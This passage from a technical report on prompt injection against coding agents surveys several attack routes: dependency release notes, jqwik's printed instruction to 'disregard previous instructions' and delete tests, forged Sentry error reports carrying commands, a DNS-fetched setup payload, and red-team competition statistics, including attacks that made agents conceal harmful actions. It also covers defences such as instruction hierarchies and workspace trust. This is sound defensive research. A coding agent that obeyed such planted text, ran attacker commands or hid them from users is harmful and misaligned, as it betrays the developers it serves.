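4. Dependabot opens a pull request in the date library and quotes the release notes.
5. The library's review workflow puts the description in an agent's prompt. An author check sees only Dependabot, which GitHub's own filter trusts.
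6. The agent reads the sentence and may approve the update with less scrutiny.

This chain is hypothetical, but each step is ordinary project work. The stranger has no connection to the date library, and its maintainers would have to read the upstream history to learn who wrote the sentence. Upstream commit messages can travel the same way, even if nobody writes release notes.

By default, GitHub gives workflows started by Dependabot a read-only token and withholds the project's ordinary secrets. This limits what an attacker can steal, but the attacker can still mislead the agent. A safer workflow could give the agent only the package's name and its old and new version numbers, which a conventional program can check. The agent would then need another source to find out whether the update breaks anything, and the best source is usually the release notes.

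### Pinning, checksums and exclusion

Pinning a dependency means specifying one exact version instead of a range. NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies and scanning packages before use. A lock file extends pinning to transitive dependencies, and its checksums let the package manager reject a download whose contents have changed. A submodule's commit identifier provides similar protection for a whole repository, and vendored code changes only through the project's own commits.

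These measures keep the text the same from one installation to the next, so a review of one version remains valid until the project changes versions. They don't show that the chosen version was safe. If a package's documentation contained a malicious instruction when somebody created the lock file, every later installation will include it. Projects that pin dependencies also still need security fixes, and many rely on update bots to propose them.

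Provenance records have the same limit. The malicious AsyncAPI versions had valid records because the project's real publishing system had released them, as in the Ultralytics attack. @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026) relays advice from GMO Flatt Security to disable installation scripts in automated builds and to use npm's minimum release age, which delays the installation of new versions. Disabling scripts alone wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the malicious code ran when a program imported the package.

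A delay helps only if somebody discovers the problem before it ends. The malicious npm campaign behind the package in Forever's AGENTS.md case went unnoticed for about two years. Persuasive text might go unnoticed even longer, since most scanners don't look for it.

Excluding package folders limits what the agent reads. Claude Code's `claudeMdExcludes` setting skips instruction files by path, so a developer could use it to block every CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md under `node_modules`. Google has suggested listing such folders in Gemini CLI's `.geminiignore`, though to speed up file searches.

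Blocking automatic loading doesn't stop an agent from opening the same file by itself. In *Agents.md isolated within a subdirectory is applied to root?*, a Cursor user found that an agent asked to look for coding guidelines had found and applied instructions from an unrelated subfolder. Hiding the whole package folder is more thorough, but the agent then has to rely on its memory or on web pages, which may be out of date and may contain text from strangers.

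Exclusion also wouldn't have stopped NVIDIA's attack, because the library wrote its AGENTS.md in the project's main folder. NVIDIA recommends restricting who can write to such files and alerting on unexpected changes. The restriction has to cover every program in the agent's container, because the library wrote the file without using the agent's editing tools. Git would have helped in this case, because it listed the new AGENTS.md as untracked.

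## Test output, build logs and runtime errors

A coding agent fixing a bug has to read test output to find out whether its change worked. Anyone who controls the code, the test data or a service that the program calls can write part of that output. Even if a package's files are hidden from the agent, the agent can still read what the package prints.

### How outsiders get text into program output

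| Output | Whose words it can contain |
|---|---|
| Assertion message, which a test prints when a check fails | The author of the test, who may have sent it in an unmerged pull request |
| Exception that repeats the program's input | Anyone who supplied the input, such as a user who attached a sample file to an issue |
| Installer message | The package's publisher |
| Compiler warning | The author of the code, because compilers often quote the line at fault and some languages let programmers write their own warnings |
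| Build log downloaded from a workflow | Anyone whose code, branch name or commit message the workflow printed |
| Error-tracking record | Anyone who can send a request to the live service |

Exceptions that repeat input are easy to overlook. Suppose a date parser prints "cannot read date" followed by the text it received. If a sample file contained a paragraph of instructions in place of a date, the parser would print all of it. Reviewing the maintainers' code for the error message wouldn't reveal the paragraph.

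Build logs can carry text from a restricted job to an agent with more access. A malicious test in a fork's `pull_request` workflow can do little damage there because the workflow has no access to secrets, but the test can print text to the log. A maintainer may later ask an agent on their own computer why the build failed. The agent then downloads the log and reads the outsider's text while it has the maintainer's access.

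### A testing library that addressed coding agents

On May 25, 2026, Johannes Link released version 1.10.0 of jqwik, his library for testing Java programs. On every test run, it printed an instruction to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), Link explains that he had banned AI-generated contributions since 2023 and wanted to irritate people who used the library with agents.

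People running the tests in a terminal didn't see the line, because jqwik also printed control codes that erased it from the screen. Build logs and coding agents capture the raw output, which still contained the line. *Protestware for coding agents* (2026) points out that the source and commit message were visible and only the terminal output hid the line, whereas hidden code usually deceives people who read the source. Few projects carefully review a small update to a testing library, but the library's output is part of what an agent reads when asked to fix a failing build.

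Snyk reports that a developer found the line in a build log two days after the release, following a Dependabot update, and that the release notes didn't mention the hidden behaviour at first. Link says he never hid the change, and that the release notes and user guide warned against using the project with AI agents. Both accounts may be accurate, because the notes could have warned against using agents without describing the printed line.

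Version 1.10.1 softened the instruction. One developer reported that Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, flagged the original line on the first test run. This case is better evidence that a routine update can put instructions in front of agents than that agents would obey them, because an order to delete code is easy to recognise.

### Fake errors in Sentry

The Sentry service collects error reports from live software. A website submits them with a key called a Data Source Name, which allows sending errors but not reading them. Visitors' browsers need the key to report crashes, so Sentry documents it as safe to include in a site's public code. Anyone can therefore copy the key and report an error that never happened.

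Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how such a report can reach a coding agent:

1. The attacker finds the key in a website's code.
2. The attacker submits a false error that includes a "Resolution" with a command to run. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its formatting makes it look identical to Sentry's own template.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry.
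4. The agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server.
5. The agent runs the command, which executes the attacker's package with the developer's privileges.

The attacker needs no GitHub account, and the project's repository can be private. Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys and says that more than 100 agents acted on its injected errors in controlled testing. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* instead says that agents at more than 100 companies ran the test code. The figure of 2,388 is a weak measure of risk, because an exposed key allows this attack only if somebody also connects an agent to Sentry. CPO Magazine says it is unclear whether attackers have used the technique.

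Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3, and Sentry added a content filter. According to CPO Magazine, the researchers say that Sentry considers the root problem technically impossible to fix and recommends placing defensive software between Sentry and the agent. If Sentry rejected reports from the public, browsers could not report real crashes. Filtering is also difficult because a real crash report may contain commands or text that a user typed into the site.

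Tenet later found a less direct route. According to SecurityWeek, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, reads a false report, adopts the attacker's fix as its own and passes it to a coding agent. As with the bots that repost issue text, the coding agent receives an outsider's text from a source it trusts.

### An accurate error message that led to an attack

A malicious error message can be accurate. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated an attack that used one for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. The repository's setup notes gave ordinary instructions to install a Python package and then initialise it.

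1. A developer asked Claude Code to get the project running.
2. Claude Code installed the requirements and tried to use the program.
3. The package stopped with an error saying that it needed initialising, and named the command to run.
4. Claude Code ran the command, which started a setup script.
5. The script looked up a text record in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, and ran the contents as a command. The attacker controlled the record and used it to open a connection for typing commands on the developer's computer.

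The developer saw only two lines of output, which reported the start of the setup and a ready environment.

The command in the error message named the package and an action but didn't indicate what the action would do. The package's source code referred to the script, and the script contained a lookup, but neither contained the attacker's command. That command was only in the DNS record, which the attacker could change at any time without making a commit. A reviewer who checked the record might find harmless text, and the next person to run the setup might still get a malicious command.

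Hall and Engelbrecht slightly overstate when they say that every file in the repository would pass review. Running downloaded text as a command is a familiar warning sign, and a reviewer could object to it without knowing what the record contained. But an agent can follow the advice in the error without opening the script.

This was one demonstration, with no success rate. A person who followed the setup notes would have run the same code, so the attack depended less on deceiving the model than on getting it to run an unfamiliar program. Agents vary in how readily they run such programs. Zhu and colleagues asked several agents to run tests that contained malicious code. The secret leaked in 51.3% of runs with Codex and GPT-5.4, 45.0% with Codex and GPT-5.5, and 12.5% with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, it leaked in 11.8%. Each rate comes from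 at most 40 runs, but the gap between Codex and OpenCode with the same model suggests that the harness matters.

### The same text in a document, a log and an error

Agents read program output to learn the result of a command they had good reason to run. Real errors often include good advice, such as the name of a missing package.

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this setting makes an instruction more persuasive. The researchers built a small to-do application and asked an agent to repair a failing test. The attacker controlled the application's backend, which stores the to-do items, but had no access to the agent's computer. The researchers put the same malicious text in a debugging document, in an existing log or in an error returned in response to the agent's own request. The task directed the agent to the relevant document or output, so the text entered its context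 every time.

| Where the text appeared | Attacks that worked, GPT-5.4-mini | Attacks that worked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Existing log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error answering the agent's request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each rate covers 45 runs, 15 for each of three attacks. The attack meant to steal an API key never worked when delivered through the document, but it worked in 93.3% of runs with both models when delivered through the error.

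The wording of the malicious messages may account for part of this gap. The ones that Fu and colleagues publish claim to come from the test harness and to give the only valid next step. Such claims sound natural in a test failure but odd in a document, and a message written for a document might have worked better there.

Program output is sometimes less effective for an attacker than other channels. *LivePI* reports that an attack with the same malicious goal can be much more effective through a channel that the system implicitly treats as a source of instructions. Its agent received messages from group chat members in the user's role and tool output in a separate role. Fu and colleagues didn't test instruction files, which harnesses present as guidance.

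In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues tried ten attacks on five models, and the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 runs (94.8%). These runs used mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, with nobody approving commands. Attacks succeeded less often in commercial harnesses. On the Python version of the application, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% with GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, and from 98.0% to 58.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

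Some of that resistance depended on wording. Attempts to change file permissions or add an attacker's login key failed every time in both products, but succeeded in 33.3% to 46.7% of runs after the researchers worded the requests more generally.

In one attack, agents received instructions to keep rebuilding and retesting until the hundredth attempt. Successful attacks used an average of 12 million tokens, compared with about 6,000 for the ordinary task. The research harness did not limit steps. A limit would curb token use but could interrupt a long, legitimate repair.

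An attacker who controls a project's backend has more power than most outsiders. The Sentry attack puts an outsider in a similar position, because when the agent looks up an error, it receives text that the outsider wrote.

### Reducing the risk without hiding the error

Harnesses often truncate long output, which may remove malicious text by chance. But the messages in Fu and colleagues' tests were only a paragraph long, and an attacker who controls a test can print one beside the failure, the part of the output most worth keeping. Truncation can also remove evidence of a bug's cause. The first of several hundred compiler errors often explains the rest, and a harness that keeps only the end of the output would discard it.

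Structured test reports are more selective. A test runner can return each test's name, result and line number as separate fields, and the harness can leave out everything else. This would have excluded the jqwik line, which wasn't part of any test's result. The agent would also lose the expected and actual values, which often explain the failure, and any debugging messages it had added. Including the error message restores the values but also lets in text from assertions and exceptions. Even a test's name can contain a sentence that an outsider wrote. Nobody appears to have measured how well truncation or structured reports prevent these attacks.

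Labelling output as untrusted loses less information, because the agent still reads everything. Fu and colleagues tested a general warning that output may contain unsafe instructions. They also tested a stricter policy that prohibited specific actions, such as reading keys, changing permissions or sending out local information. For each attack, they added a legitimate task that called for a similar action.

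| Instruction to the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks that worked | Claude Sonnet 4.5: legitimate tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks that worked | GPT-5.4-mini: legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 94.7% | 100% | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Strict policy | 6.0% | 60.7% | 11.3% | 20.7% |

Claude mostly disregarded the general warning. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* similarly reports that agents in Tenet's tests ran the attacker's code even when told to ignore it. The strict policy stopped most attacks but also blocked much useful work. With GPT-5.4-mini, for example, the agent completed only 20.0% of the tasks that required installing a legitimate package.

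The rule against attacker-prescribed retries was the exception. It stopped every retry attack but still let both models rebuild the cache once, because repetition distinguished the attack from normal work. By contrast, reading a network setting can be part of an attack or a repair, so a rule based only on the action can't separate them.

Fu and colleagues suggest that harnesses also consider where the output came from. For example, a backend could report its own errors but couldn't prompt the agent to change a developer's login keys. They didn't test this approach, which would require the harness to track each message's source. It could also block a correct diagnosis when a service fails because of a setting on the developer's computer.

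Hall and Engelbrecht recommend showing what a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. In their demonstration, this would have revealed the DNS record's contents before they were executed. The harness would need to run the copy it showed, because a second lookup could return something different. It also can't always predict what a program will download without running it.

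Reading a command's scripts before running it interferes less with debugging than hiding the error does, but it slows the agent down because installing an ordinary project may run many scripts. Running the command in a container without the developer's credentials limits the damage even if nobody reads the scripts, but the agent then can't reproduce a fault that appears only when the program logs in to a real service.

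## Why coding agents follow instructions found in repository text

A coding agent can follow instructions in a stranger's bug report for three reasons. The model reads instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Its training rewards it for following instructions in issues, READMEs and contribution guides, because the task usually requires it. The harness also determines which text the model receives as guidance.

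### One sequence of tokens

The harness sends the model separate messages, but the model receives them as a single sequence, with special tokens marking where a system message, a user message or a tool result begins. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) compares how providers arrange this. One of OpenAI's interfaces gives tool results their own message type, while Anthropic's puts them in marked blocks inside user messages. In both cases the markers are more tokens for the model to interpret, and they can't guarantee that it won't act on the text that follows.

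The model has to learn what the markers mean. Providers deliberately train it to prioritize system and user messages. According to He and colleagues, ordinary training data has a similar effect, because assistants in recorded conversations nearly always follow the system message.

Learned behavior is less reliable than a rule in a conventional program. Attackers have exploited this by putting fake role markers in tool output, so that the model mistakes an outsider's text for a more privileged message. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models did not follow the higher-priority instruction. Better markers help only if the model has learned to respect them. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out this limit in StruQ, a method that uses special tokens to show the model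 where instructions came from.

### Training to do what the project asks

An agent working on SWE-bench Verified gets credit for fixing the bug described in an issue. A useful agent also follows the setup steps in a README and the formatting rules in a contribution guide. Training therefore has to teach a model to act on much of what it reads, and then to recognize the exceptions.

Training a model to follow instructions conflicts with training it to be safe. *IH-Challenge*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, notes that instruction training can push a model to comply with malicious instructions, while safety training often makes it too cautious about harmless ones.

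The task a user assigns also affects how an agent interprets what it finds. Zhu and colleagues tested agents on real projects containing malicious code. In runs where the agent had read the poisoned file, the secret leaked 51.3% of the time when the user had asked it to run the tests, and 26.4% of the time when the user had asked it to install and build the project. The agent warned the user in 11.3% of the testing runs and 35.7% of the installation runs. In one project, the agent noticed a suspicious installation script while preparing the environment, but when it was asked to run the tests, it read a poisoned test file, assumed the file was part of the test setup and carried on. The malicious code was in a different file for each task, though, so the type of file may explain some of the gap.

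The study also varied the wording of the request while keeping the task and the attack the same. Zhu and colleagues collected 635 usable prompts from screenshots on social media, sorted them into 15 styles and chose three to compare with a plain baseline. A language model rewrote each task in each style.

| Style of request | Secret leaked | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.2% | 11.8% |
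| Chatty and vague | 20.6% | 11.2% |
| Very short | 19.4% | 10.6% |
| Vague, with typing errors | 26.2% | 8.1% |

Very short requests reduced the odds of a leak by 29% compared with the baseline (95% confidence interval 2% to 49%). Requests with typing errors had higher odds of a leak, but the increase was not significant.

The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the effect of short requests. In one, the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the poisoned file. In the other, it does less work. An example supports the second explanation. The baseline request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, while the short request led to 37 tool calls and two test commands, and the agent stopped before reaching the malicious tests. The second explanation also fits the table better, because agents given short requests didn't warn users more often.

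Wording had a much smaller effect than the task, and even that effect may be overstated. The overall difference between the three wording styles was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the researchers had chosen those styles partly because they stood out in a preliminary experiment on the same benchmark.

### What the harness presents as guidance

The same words can have different authority depending on how they enter the context. If an agent opens a README with a file-reading tool, the text is a tool result and ranks below the user's request. If the harness loads the same text at the start as project instructions, it can rank equal to or above the user's request. He et al. therefore determined a text's rank from the requests that harnesses actually sent to models, not from file names. This difference in rank probably helps explain why Isbarov et al. found that the same instructions worked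 in an instruction file but mostly failed in a pull request's description.

A harness can also raise a text's level of authority during a task. When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the harness typically presents the request as a user message, even if the first agent copied it from a stranger's file. He et al. found that attackers could exploit this kind of promotion in all six coding harnesses they tested. Training the subagent to respect roles more strictly wouldn't help, because it would then give the incorrect label more weight.

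### "Skip the integration tests"

Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together. They can be slow and may need a database the agent can't reach, so a maintainer might reasonably tell agents to skip them. An outsider whose pull request breaks the login system might also want the agent to skip them, so that the fault goes undetected.

| Where the agent finds the sentence | Author | How it reaches the model | Should the agent comply? |
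|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Maintainer | User message | Yes |
| AGENTS.md on the main branch | Maintainer | Project instructions | Usually |
| AGENTS.md in an unmerged fork | Outsider | Project instructions | No |
| A comment the agent fetched | Maintainer | Tool result | Probably |
| A comment the agent fetched | Outsider | Tool result | No |
| Output from a test | The test's author | Tool result | Not for that reason alone |

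The wording is the same in every row, and the two versions of AGENTS.md also have the same role. So do the two comments. A filter that sees only the sentence has to treat every case alike. If a fraction *p* of the occurrences are legitimate, its lowest possible error rate is

min(p, 1 − p)

If maintainers write a given sentence 95% of the time and attackers write it the other 5%, a filter that always allows the sentence is wrong 5% of the time, and one that always blocks it is wrong 95% of the time. Training the filter on the sentence's wording can't reduce its error rate below 5%. The surrounding text may contain clues, but an attacker can write that too.

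To decide whether to follow an instruction to skip the tests, a coding agent needs the instruction's provenance (a record of who wrote it and how it arrived) and whether a maintainer has accepted it. Even accurate provenance doesn't settle which changes the instruction covers, since a maintainer who wrote it for spelling fixes may not want it applied to changes in the login code. If the agent skips the tests, it can limit the damage from a wrong decision by reporting that it did so and where it found the instruction, so that the user can run them.

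### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, a policy that gives priority to system messages, then user messages, then tool results when their instructions conflict. The team trained GPT-3.5 on invented examples of such conflicts. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the hierarchy as the first attempt to solve the problem through training. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user.

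Guo and colleagues express the policy as a procedure. It begins with B₀, the set of all possible responses. Each role *i*, from highest to lowest priority, then specifies a set Cᵢ of responses that satisfy its instructions:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if any response satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the user says "run every test" and a tool result contains the instruction "skip the integration tests", the model can't follow both, so it ignores the tool result. But if the user says only "fix issue 412", skipping the tests is compatible with the request, and this procedure lets the tool result restrict what the agent does. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is stricter because, according to He and colleagues, it by default gives tool results no authority to issue instructions. An agent that follows this rule has to treat a contribution guide it opens as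 information about what the user probably wants.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses:

1. A task gives the model a simple high-priority rule, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret.
2. A second model writes a lower-priority message meant to make it break the rule, tests the message and revises it.
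3. A short program checks the response, and the trained model receives a reward if it kept to the rule.

Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and resistance to a fixed set of OpenAI's prompt injection attacks rose from 44% to 100%. When 127 paid workers attacked the models and could refine their attacks, the share of tasks on which an attack worked fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, or 7.1% with a second model monitoring the output. These workers attacked simple tasks like those used in training, so their results don't show how a coding agent would perform. An automated attacker trained against the improved model gradually became more successful.

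The training tasks included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones. When the researchers left these requests out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A coding agent trained without such requests might refuse to follow the reproduction steps in a real bug report.

### Measuring separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposes a way to measure how differently a model treats the two. Let *s* be an instruction, *d* the data it applies to, and *x* an unrelated instruction called a probe. The model *g* receives the probe once with the instruction and once with the data. Its separation score is the average difference D between the two sets of likely outputs:

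sep(g) = E[D(g(s + x, d), g(s, x + d))]

For example, *s* could be "summarise this bug report", *d* the report and *x* "name the capital of France". A model with good separation would name Paris only when the probe is in the instruction. If the probe's position made no difference, the score would be zero. The test set contains 9,160 pairs of instructions and data.

*ASIDE* (2025) uses the same test to evaluate models with the separation built into their architecture. It also measures how often they carry out ordinary instructions, since a change that improved separation could make a model less useful. Even with such an architecture, the harness still has to mark which text is data. That is straightforward for a passage to be summarised but difficult for an issue, which contains both a description of a fault and a request for a change. A high separation score would show that a model can follow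 the division it is given, but not that the harness divided the text correctly.

### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents. In the coding scenarios, attackers could write in places such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request's description.

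Each attacker could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to cause. An attack generally counted as a success only if the model took that action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times.

| Setting | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Tool use, such as email or shopping | 4.82% |
| Computer use through a graphical interface | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

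Across all settings, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because of the concealment rule, these figures understate how often models took the harmful action. Gemini did so in about 16% of attempts, and the more robust models in 1% to 3%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

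More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a science benchmark was weak and not significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), and Dziemian and colleagues consider the model family and its training more important. When the researchers repeated a selection of successful attacks, those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, one of the stronger models, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

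With few changes, one attack template succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. It described the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, which led models to treat a stranger's text as system instructions. Dziemian (2026) adds in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that successes continued at a roughly constant rate.

The percentages don't measure how likely a real project is to suffer an attack. Real attackers usually know less about the agent's task, and the organisers turned off vendors' filters. But participants had only one turn to influence the agent, and most models ran with their reasoning mode off. The models also date from 2025. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's centre for testing AI, argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers keep changing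 too.

### Results for newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. VentureBeat and the marketing agency blog Digital Applied (2026) relay Anthropic's coding results. The Opus 5 figures are from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The figures for OpenAI's models are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

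| Model | Setting | Who published the result | Type of attack | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Anthropic | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Anthropic | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | Coding | Anthropic | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mixed | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 attempts | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
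| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mixed | OpenAI | Automated attacker | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mixed | OpenAI | Automated attacker | 0.21% |

The rows are not a ranking. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a worse coding result, probably because the tests differed. OpenAI also used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra, so Astra may do better against GPT-Red than against an unfamiliar attacker. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time.

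The choice of attacks can change the measured success rate nearly tenfold. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a Gray Swan test that used only very strong attacks had a success rate of 4.7% for single attempts and 63% within 100 attempts. The rate also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it used a graphical interface without safeguards, an attack succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

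If each attempt on Opus 5 were an independent 0.2% chance, 15 attempts would succeed with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ = 3.0%

The measured figure of 2.0% is lower, which suggests that failures cluster in certain scenarios where an attacker may succeed repeatedly, while attacks almost never succeed in others.

UK AISI's *CodeIPI*, a benchmark of fixed attacks on coding agents, also shows progress. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 40% of injections in code comments, while newer models resisted 90% to 100%. But the comparison covers only 140 attacks across four models. A model told the user that it had found an injection in only one case. Otherwise the models ignored or followed the instructions without mentioning them, so a user would rarely learn of an attack.

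### Is better training closing the problem?

The newest results show that models don't inevitably follow instructions in repository text just because they read everything as one sequence. Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's test was about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. No attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In replays of real attacks from GitHub, some models resisted much better than others.

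The opposing view is that a model can't be the trust boundary, however well it scores. Its supporters argue that even a low success rate matters, because an attacker can often try again with little effort. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier 1% success rate as a meaningful risk. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences outside the model that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions. Microsoft's FIDES does this by tracking where information came from and enforcing fixed rules about its use.

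Each view fits some attacks better than others. Hardly any maintainer would want an agent to post the project's access token in a public comment, so a model can learn to refuse that request whoever makes it. But training can't teach a model to tell a malicious instruction to "skip the integration tests" from a legitimate one if both appear in the same context. The second view is stronger for such instructions, and the harness has to give the model the instruction's source or limit the consequences of following it.

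A long public competition against current coding agents, with the vendors' filters on and results reported by number of attempts, would help show how much to trust the model. If successes stopped after the first few thousand attempts, that would support the optimists. If they continued at a steady rate, as they did in 2025, maintainers would have to assume that a persistent attacker will eventually get through.

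The other is a test that gives agents the same ordinary instruction from a maintainer and from an outsider, with and without a reliable author label. None of the tests above does this. Researchers would need to count legitimate instructions the agent refused as well as malicious ones it followed, because an agent that ignored every comment would otherwise get a perfect score. If correct labels led models to the right decision even when attackers adapted, the harness could label the text and leave the model to enforce the boundary. If models still made mistakes, the harness would have to withhold the text or block the resulting actions itself.

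## Workspace trust in code editors and coding agents

Code editors had to deal with untrusted projects before coding agents did. A project can contain editor settings as well as source code, and some of these settings name programs to run. Someone who only wanted to look at a stranger's code could therefore run part of it by opening the folder. Many editors now prompt the user to confirm that they trust a folder before applying such settings, and coding agents have adopted the same prompt.

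### Vim, Emacs, Git and direnv

Vim, a text editor from the early 1990s, reads modelines, which are lines near the start or end of a file that set options such as the tab width. Vim limits what a modeline can do, but in 2019 a researcher found a way around the limits that let a text file run commands when opened. Emacs, an older editor, lets a file set some of the editor's variables. It applies values marked as safe and prompts the user about the rest, and the user can save an approved value for next time.

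A repository's configuration can name programs for Git to run, so another user on the same computer could attack someone by putting a malicious repository in a folder above the victim's. Since 2022, Git has refused to work in a repository that belongs to another user unless its path is on a list called `safe.directory`. The check doesn't cover a project the user has cloned, because the copy belongs to the user.

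direnv sets environment variables when a programmer enters a folder, by running a script called `.envrc`. The programmer has to approve the script first. direnv then stores a digest calculated from the script's path and contents, and if anyone edits the script, the digest no longer matches and direnv blocks it until the programmer approves it again. Git's list records a location, while direnv's approval applies to exact content. Editors and coding agents have mostly used locations.

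### Visual Studio Code and JetBrains

Microsoft added Workspace Trust to Visual Studio Code (VS Code) in 2021. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, a new folder now opens in Restricted Mode, and the user can click a banner to trust the folder.

| Feature | How a project could misuse it | In Restricted Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A task in the repository can run a script | VS Code asks for trust before running or even listing tasks |
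| Terminal | The shell may run files from the folder when it starts | VS Code asks for trust before opening one |
| Debugging | It can launch programs from the project | Off |
| Project settings | A setting can point to a malicious program | VS Code ignores the risky ones |
| Extensions | An extension may run a program that the settings name | Off or limited, unless the extension supports Restricted Mode |
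| AI agents | An agent may follow malicious text | Off |

Restricted Mode can't contain a malicious extension that the user has already installed, because the extension can ignore it.

The first version showed a large dialog that blocked the window. Microsoft (2021) acknowledged complaints that it appeared for every new folder. The dialog is now off by default, which is probably safer because users can read the code without first answering a question about it.

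VS Code stores each trust decision as a path on a list. Trusting a parent folder also covers all its subfolders, so Microsoft suggests keeping trusted repositories under one parent and unfamiliar ones under another. Because the list holds only paths, VS Code doesn't ask again after a pull or a branch switch. It also trusts some managed environments automatically, including GitHub Codespaces, where the RoguePilot attack on Copilot took place.

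JetBrains' editors, such as IntelliJ IDEA, show a similar trust prompt, partly because importing a project can run its build scripts. The user can trust the project or its whole parent folder, preview the project in a safe mode, or decline to open it. Zed also starts every project in a restricted mode, but it still runs tools the user has installed for all projects.

### What coding agents load before and after consent

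Claude Code shows a trust dialog when someone starts an interactive session in a new folder, and Anthropic says Claude Code saves the answer for that folder. The MCP servers in a project's `.mcp.json` have their own approval prompt. Codex loads a project's configuration files only if the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

Gemini CLI gives the user more information for deciding whether to trust a folder. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, it scans the folder before the user answers, and the dialog lists the custom commands, MCP servers, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session), skills and changed settings it found. The dialog also flags dangerous settings, such as one that approves tools automatically. If the user declines, Gemini CLI still runs, but it ignores the project's settings and environment files, doesn't connect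 to MCP servers and asks before using any tool.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether this protection is on by default. *Trusted Folders* describes it as off, while *Gemini CLI settings (/settings command)* lists it as on. The *Gemini CLI release notes* record a January 2026 change that made new folders untrusted by default, so the *Trusted Folders* page is probably out of date.

When Gemini CLI is connected to a code editor, the editor's trust setting for a folder overrides Gemini CLI's own list of trusted folders. A user who trusted a folder so that VS Code could run its tests may therefore have trusted it for the agent as well.

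Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) compared the dialogs of four command-line agents. In all four, a malicious project could start its own MCP server as soon as the user accepted the dialog. An MCP server is an ordinary program, so it can read any file the user can, including private keys and files in other projects.

| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Preselected answer |
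|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
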